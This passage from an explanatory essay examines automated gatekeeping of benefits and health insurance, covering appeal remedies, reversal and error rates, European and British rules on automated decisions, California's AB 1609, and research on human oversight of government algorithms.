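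People whose care workers used Medicaid's tracking apps told Mateescu they feared that any departure from routine could invite scrutiny or cost them hours of care. Their account is closer to the loop, but although this fear affected their daily lives, it is not evidence that they lied.

The loop becomes plausible when telling the truth can itself trigger a false accusation. Suppose a carer with 36 true hours also has a small Saturday job, which the programme allows. If she declares it, the software has a 5 per cent chance of misreading her wages and stopping a payment worth 100 to her, an expected loss of 5. If she leaves it out, the agency has a 1 per cent chance of finding out and taking 200, an expected loss of 2. She is entitled to the payment either way, but she has a reason to conceal a harmless fact, and she will look dishonest if the agency discovers it.

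Stricter checks could make this better or worse. If the agency became five times as likely to discover the job but made no more false accusations, she would expect to lose 10 by concealing it, so she would declare it. If the agency flagged more people, so that both risks doubled, she would expect to lose 10 by telling the truth and only 4 by concealing the job. Denmark's third-party records seem to be the first kind of check, and MiDAS the second. No study described here measured whether people disclosed less after a wave of false accusations. Researchers could test this by comparing what claimants in Michigan and neighbouring states reported before and after 2013.

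## Appeals and the right to reach a person

Michigan later refunded some of the money it had taken from people whom MiDAS wrongly accused, but only after pursuing them for repayment. The seventh step of the argument is that appeal does not repair the harm done by automated gatekeepers. Testing this step requires some idea of what a fair decision looks like. Scholars have several such ideas in the field of administrative justice, which concerns the fairness of official decisions about individuals and the means of correcting them.

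### Mashaw's three models

In *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw examined how the US Social Security Administration decided claims for disability benefits. He found that people judged the system by three standards, each reasonable alone but hard to combine with the others.

Mashaw called the first model bureaucratic rationality. Officials collect the right facts and apply the programme's rules to them correctly and cheaply. Under the second model, professional treatment, someone like a doctor or social worker judges what would help the client. The third, moral judgment, resembles a trial, in which an impartial person hears the client's side and decides what the client deserves.

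An accurate processor would confirm that the carer typed 30 and that the threshold is 35, then refuse her. A professional would ask what she and her relative need. A judge would listen to her account of the bad weeks and consider whether she has a fair claim to the payment.

Automated screening fits the first model. It applies one rule to everybody at little cost and leaves out the professional and the hearing. It can fail even by that model's standard, as MiDAS and Robodebt did when they applied their rules to misleading averages of people's earnings.

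Mashaw thought accurate processing suited a programme with so many claims, but doubted that appeals could keep it accurate. In "The Management Side of Due Process" (1974), Mashaw argued for quality control, in which an agency samples its own decisions and looks for mistakes. Sampling can find errors that nobody appealed, so it is better than appeals at detecting problems like the faulty earnings averages. But an inspector who sampled the carer's file would find that the agency had applied the rule correctly. Quality control would help her only if the inspector also asked whether the rule had excluded someone the programme was meant for.

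### Four remedies

The word "appeal" can cover remedies that do quite different things.

| Remedy | What happens | What it could do for the carer |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of data | The agency fixes a wrong entry and applies the rule again | Nothing, because 30 is the right figure |
| Internal review | Another official in the same agency reconsiders the decision | Help her, if the official can ask about the bad weeks and act on the answer |
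| Independent appeal | A tribunal or outside reviewer decides | The same, from someone who does not work for the agency |
| Transfer on request | A member of staff takes over from the software | Let her explain, but change nothing unless that person has the power to |

An appeal restores discretion only if the reviewer can both hear new facts and change the result. Australia's aged-care assessors can hear everything an older person tells them but cannot replace the software's result. A reviewer who could overturn any decision but read only the form would see the number 30 and confirm the refusal.

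Even a reviewer with both powers must follow the law. If a statute sets the threshold at 35 hours in an ordinary week, a tribunal cannot lower it to 30, though it can decide what "ordinary" means and whether lying awake counts as care. Such a ruling could also help other carers if it bound the agency in later cases.

Britain's Personal Independence Payment (PIP), which helps with the extra costs of disability, offers some evidence that new facts matter. A health professional usually assesses the claimant and an official decides, so PIP is not an automated gatekeeper, but the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) publishes unusually full figures on what happens to its decisions. A claimant who disagrees must first ask for an internal review, called a mandatory reconsideration, and can then appeal to an independent tribunal.

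In 2019 the department began contacting claimants during the internal review, where appropriate, for more evidence. The share of reviews that changed an award rose from 23 per cent in January to 39 per cent in December, according to DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026). Other things may have changed that year, and the share has since fallen to 26 per cent. Still, one would expect such a rise if earlier reviewers had confirmed some refusals because nobody had asked the claimant for more information.

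The claimant can speak to the tribunal and submit evidence that the department never saw, provided it concerns their circumstances at the time of the decision. In the Upper Tribunal case *PD v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (PIP)* (2026), Judge Johnston ruled that a lower tribunal had acted unfairly by going ahead without an appellant who had asked to take part. Under Mashaw's third model, hearing the person is part of making the decision fair, whatever the documents show.

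### How many people appeal

The largest recent figures come from American health insurance. Private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans, which cover more than half of the people on Medicare and usually require prior authorisation for expensive care. In 2024 these insurers refused 4.1 million requests in whole or part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the appealed refusals.

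Appeals are much rarer in the marketplace plans that people buy for themselves under the Affordable Care Act. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers claims for treatment that patients had already received. Insurers on the federal marketplace refused about 85 million in-network claims, and patients appealed about 3 in every 1,000 of these. KFF reports that insurers upheld 66 per cent of the appealed refusals, though its own counts give 63 per cent.

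A patient who loses this internal appeal may be able to go to an independent reviewer, but only about 4 per cent of those who lost did so. In a 2023 survey, just 40 per cent of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers refused 12 per cent of standard prior authorisation requests in Medicare Advantage and 18 per cent in the marketplace. They reversed 67 per cent of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage and 43 per cent in the marketplace. The 2025 figures leave out urgent requests and smaller insurers, so the fall from 80.7 to 67 per cent in Medicare Advantage does not necessarily mean that insurers became stricter.

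Automatic independent review may explain part of the gap between the markets. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, whereas a marketplace patient has to ask for one. Federal inspectors have suggested that this makes Medicare Advantage insurers consider the first appeal more carefully. The markets also differ in many other ways, including their patients' ages, so the comparison does not prove that automatic review contributes to the gap.

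Between January 2021 and December 2025, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions made 3.6 million initial decisions on Personal Independence Payment after an assessment. Claimants appealed 7 per cent of them. The department conceded 19 per cent of these appeals before the hearing, and tribunals ruled for the claimant in 65 per cent of the cases they heard. Claimants' success rate at hearings was 67 per cent in April to June 2026, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). The average benefits case that the tribunal closed in those months had taken 37 weeks.

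A claimant who wins an appeal gets the money late, but a patient may have gone without care in the meantime. Winning also may not prevent the next refusal, because an appeal can correct one decision without changing whatever caused it. The Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026), which helps patients with appeals, cites a nursing-home operator who had to help residents appeal up to 12 times to continue their stays, and who won every time.

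### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

The people who appeal Medicare Advantage refusals are a small and unusual group. They may have the strongest cases, the most serious illnesses or the most helpful doctors. The figures therefore do not show that insurers wrongly refuse about 80 per cent of all the requests they turn down.

Suppose two agencies each refuse 1,000 people. At each agency, 100 of those people appeal and 80 win. The first agency wrongly refused 100 people, most of whom knew the decision was wrong and appealed. The second wrongly refused 800, but people appealed more or less at random. Both agencies would publish a reversal rate of 80 per cent, although 10 per cent of the first agency's refusals were wrong, compared with 80 per cent of the second's.

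The Medicare Advantage figures give only a very wide range for the share of refusals that were wrong. About 9 per cent of all refusals in 2024 were successfully appealed. The error rate could therefore be anywhere from 9 per cent, if every refusal that nobody appealed was right, to 98 per cent, if all of those were wrong.

Even with these limits in mind, a reversal doesn't necessarily mean the first decision was a mistake. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal. In that case the insurer may have correctly applied its rule to incomplete information, although the patient still waited for care they should have had. Reviewers can also make mistakes.

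Governments can make the opposite mistake by dividing reversals by all decisions. UK Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) records that when a member of the House of Lords asked what proportion of PIP assessments a tribunal overturns, the minister, Baroness Sherlock, answered 3 per cent. That figure is correct, but it does not mean that the other 97 per cent were right. More than half of the initial decisions were awards, which few people had reason to challenge, and many claimants with a good case may have given up. The figure also leaves out decisions that the department changed itself, which bring the total to roughly 7 per cent.

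To find the error rate, an agency would have to review a random sample of unappealed refusals as carefully as it reviews appeals. The reviewers would need to contact the clients as well as read their files.

### When the earlier answer was false

A client who has already misdescribed her case may be unable to use even a good appeal. Suppose the carer entered 35 when the true figure was 30, and the agency then refused her because a document was missing. If she asks for a hearing, she must either defend the false figure to someone who can ask what she did on a particular day, or admit the true one and give the agency a reason to question her credibility.

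Her explanation that the form gave her no way to answer truthfully would be accurate, but a carer with a steady 30 hours would give the same explanation after being caught.

A good hearing was worth 70 to her when she had told the truth from the start. Suppose that her false answer halves her 80 per cent chance of winning the payment of 100 and creates a 30 per cent chance of a penalty of 100. The hearing still costs 10, so it is now worth 40 − 10 − 30 = 0, and she has no reason to ask for it. People who adapted to a bad rule by lying can therefore lose the remedy for it, which makes the seventh step more plausible for them than for clients who told the truth.

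An agency could let people correct an earlier answer without penalty. If the offer never expired, more people might overstate their hours and admit it only when questioned. British tax law deals with a similar problem by setting lower minimum penalties for people who disclose an error before they have reason to think the authority is about to discover it. A benefits agency could do the same and also record why the client gave the false answer. If many carers explained that their hours varied, the agency would learn that its form doesn't suit people with variable hours.

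If she entered 35 because she sincerely read "ordinary week" as an average, she is in a better position because she can explain the number without admitting a lie. An official may still doubt that she read the question that way at the time.

### What European law gives the client

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. Organisations can still automate these decisions if this is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it. Under the first two exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, as it often would for a public benefit, that law must provide suitable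 safeguards, which can vary.

An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in the SCHUFA case of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, produced the scores and argued that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender draws strongly on it.

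In February 2025 the court ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who had been refused a telephone contract costing ten euros a month because of a score from Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that she was entitled to know, in understandable terms, how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to produce the score, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the company claimed that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, a court or regulator would have to weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

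The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how different data would have changed the result. For the carer, that could mean "You would have qualified at 35 hours", which helps both honest and dishonest clients. The ruling limits how far organisations can keep reasons secret to stop people from gaming their rules.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing Article 22 as part of a package to simplify digital law (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups that opposed the change, said it would have weakened a prohibition that has limited exceptions. EDRi later reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that member states had dropped the change from a draft compromise.

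Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people the right to a clear explanation of the part an AI system played in a decision that seriously affects them, even if an official made the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, including recruitment and eligibility for essential public benefits, but it does not entitle people to a new decision.

An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main duties for those high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. Article 86 is not among the eleven changes that *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists and is in a different chapter from those duties, so its original start date of 2 August 2026 seems to stand. But the right applies only to decisions that use a high-risk system, and it is unclear how much it can help a client before the rules for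 those systems take effect.

Article 86 might not help the carer anyway. The Act's definition of AI is meant to exclude software that only follows rules written entirely by people, such as a form that compares 30 with 35. Article 22 has no such limit, so the older privacy law may protect her better than the newer law on AI.

### The British rules

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules, in force since February 2026, let organisations make significant decisions by software alone in most cases, provided they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

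Stricter limits remain for sensitive information, such as health data. An organisation that uses it for a fully automated decision generally needs the person's explicit consent, or a legal basis together with a substantial public interest. A disability claim would normally be subject to these limits because it depends on medical facts.

Under the Act, a decision is automated if there was no meaningful human involvement in it. An official who only clicks "approve" should not count as meaningful involvement, but ministers can make regulations about what does. For most clients, the British rules have moved the protection from before the decision to after it, so the software may refuse the carer first, and she then has to ask for a person. The right is of little use to someone who does not know about it or cannot face another form.

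### California's fifteen minutes

California has passed a law on the narrower problem of reaching a person at a company. The governor signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The law (text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609*, 2026) applies to private businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These businesses may not pretend that a chatbot is human, and during business hours they must give customers a simple way to ask for a person.

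A business must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to arrange an appointment within one business day. Once somebody answers, the business must try to keep each further wait below 15 minutes and the total wait below an hour. The rules would apply to many of the customer-service dead ends that bank customers complained about in 2023.

AB 1609 leaves large gaps. It covers private businesses, not government agencies, so it does not help the carer. It exempts hospitals for matters such as billing, appointments and prior authorisation. It also exempts credit reporting agencies and certain telephone and water services that already follow state rules. Services with a free version fall outside the definition, which may exclude many online accounts.

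Only a public prosecutor can enforce the law, so customers cannot sue under it. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. A business can also meet the good-faith standard by using commercially reasonable practices designed to comply with the law.

More important for the seventh step, AB 1609 doesn't require the person who answers to have any power to change the decision. A customer could reach an employee in 14 minutes and hear the same refusal the chatbot gave. The Office of Assemblymember Zbur (2026), who wrote the bill, argued that automated systems struggle with situations that need judgement or flexibility, but a human agent who must follow a script would struggle with them too.

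Business groups objected for different reasons. The CalChamber (2026) coalition warned that the requirements would be expensive and could raise prices and lower the quality of service. Quality could fall if a company moved its most experienced staff to answering simple questions within the time limit. A company could avoid some of the cost by letting its chatbot solve more problems, since the duty begins only when a customer asks for a person.

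### Whether a human reviewer helps

Most of these laws assume that a person can correct what software gets wrong. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that rely on this assumption. Some only restrict decisions made by software alone, others require that staff be able to overrule the software, and the strictest require meaningful human input.

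Green found two flaws in these policies. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do the job the policies give them. They may accept a wrong recommendation because they trust the software, or reject a good one for poor reasons. The second flaw, which follows from the first, is that having a person involved makes a bad algorithm look acceptable, and the agency and its supplier can blame an employee for the result.

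This description may fit the Polish counsellors who rarely changed a computer-generated profile and the Dutch officials who went along with suspicions about parents.

However, some evidence suggests that people can catch a system's errors. In "A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop" (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied call workers who used the child-maltreatment score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. For a time, a fault caused the software to display some wrong scores. The workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. They had other information about the families, which probably helped them notice when a score did not fit.

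This suggests that oversight works better when the reviewer has information the software lacks. Green discusses the person who judges a result when the software produces it, often from the same data. An appeal reviewer also hears from the client, who has good reason to point out a mistake. Green's evidence is therefore a stronger objection to routine approval than to a proper hearing, but it also applies to an appeal if the reviewer sees only the file and the software's recommendation.

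Another reply is that there are reasons besides accuracy to involve a person. The philosopher and computer scientist Reuben Binns argued in "Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops" (2020) that treating someone as an individual requires human judgement about their case. In "A Right to a Human Decision" (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq doubted that people should have a general right to human decisions, since these can be worse than machine ones, and proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. Calibration would have helped the people MiDAS accused, but it would not help the carer, because software can be perfectly calibrated to a rule that leaves out her bad weeks.

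Green does not want agencies to abandon human oversight. An agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve the plan before the algorithm is used. One way to get such evidence would be to slip some deliberately wrong results into the reviewers' ordinary work and count how many they correct.

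### Appeals drafted by AI

Software can also make appeals easier to write. In 2024 the software engineer Holden Karau launched Fight Health Insurance, a free service that uses AI to draft an appeal letter from a patient's refusal notice. A general chatbot can do much the same. Since so few people appeal, making the process even modestly easier could produce many more cases. If people appealed twice the share of Medicare Advantage refusals that they did in 2024, insurers would receive about 470,000 more appeals a year.

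British benefit tribunals received 46,000 appeals in April to June 2026, 55 per cent more than a year earlier. Appeals about PIP rose by 52 per cent. The official statistics do not attribute the rise to AI, and there are ordinary explanations. DWP's figures imply that it refused roughly a fifth more new PIP claims in the quarter to April 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025. It also completed 42 per cent more internal reviews, and claimants cannot appeal until their review is complete. AI may have added to the number of appeals, but these figures cannot show by how much.

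Whatever the cause, the tribunals could not keep up. They closed 31,000 cases in those three months, and 129,000 were still open at the end of June. At that rate it would take just over a year to clear them even if no new appeals arrived. If enough people use an assistant that saves the carer an evening of writing, it could add months to everyone's wait. The overall burden on her, counting both the writing and the wait, might therefore rise.

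Easier drafting could still make appeals fairer, since they now favour people who write well or know someone who does. But an assistant could invent a detail, such as a night in hospital, and the carer might not notice it before she sends the letter. A reviewer who discovers that the detail is false may disbelieve the true parts of the letter.

Agencies may respond by using software to read the appeal letters. That could help if the software sends unusual appeals to a person with time to consider them. But if one program writes the appeal and another rejects it, nobody at the agency has heard the client's case.

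More appeals would at least make it easier to estimate how many refusals were wrong. If half of all refused clients appealed and 60 per cent of those appeals succeeded, between 30 and 80 per cent of the refusals would have been wrong, assuming the reviewers were right. That range is still wide, but much narrower than the 9 to 98 per cent that the Medicare Advantage figures allow.
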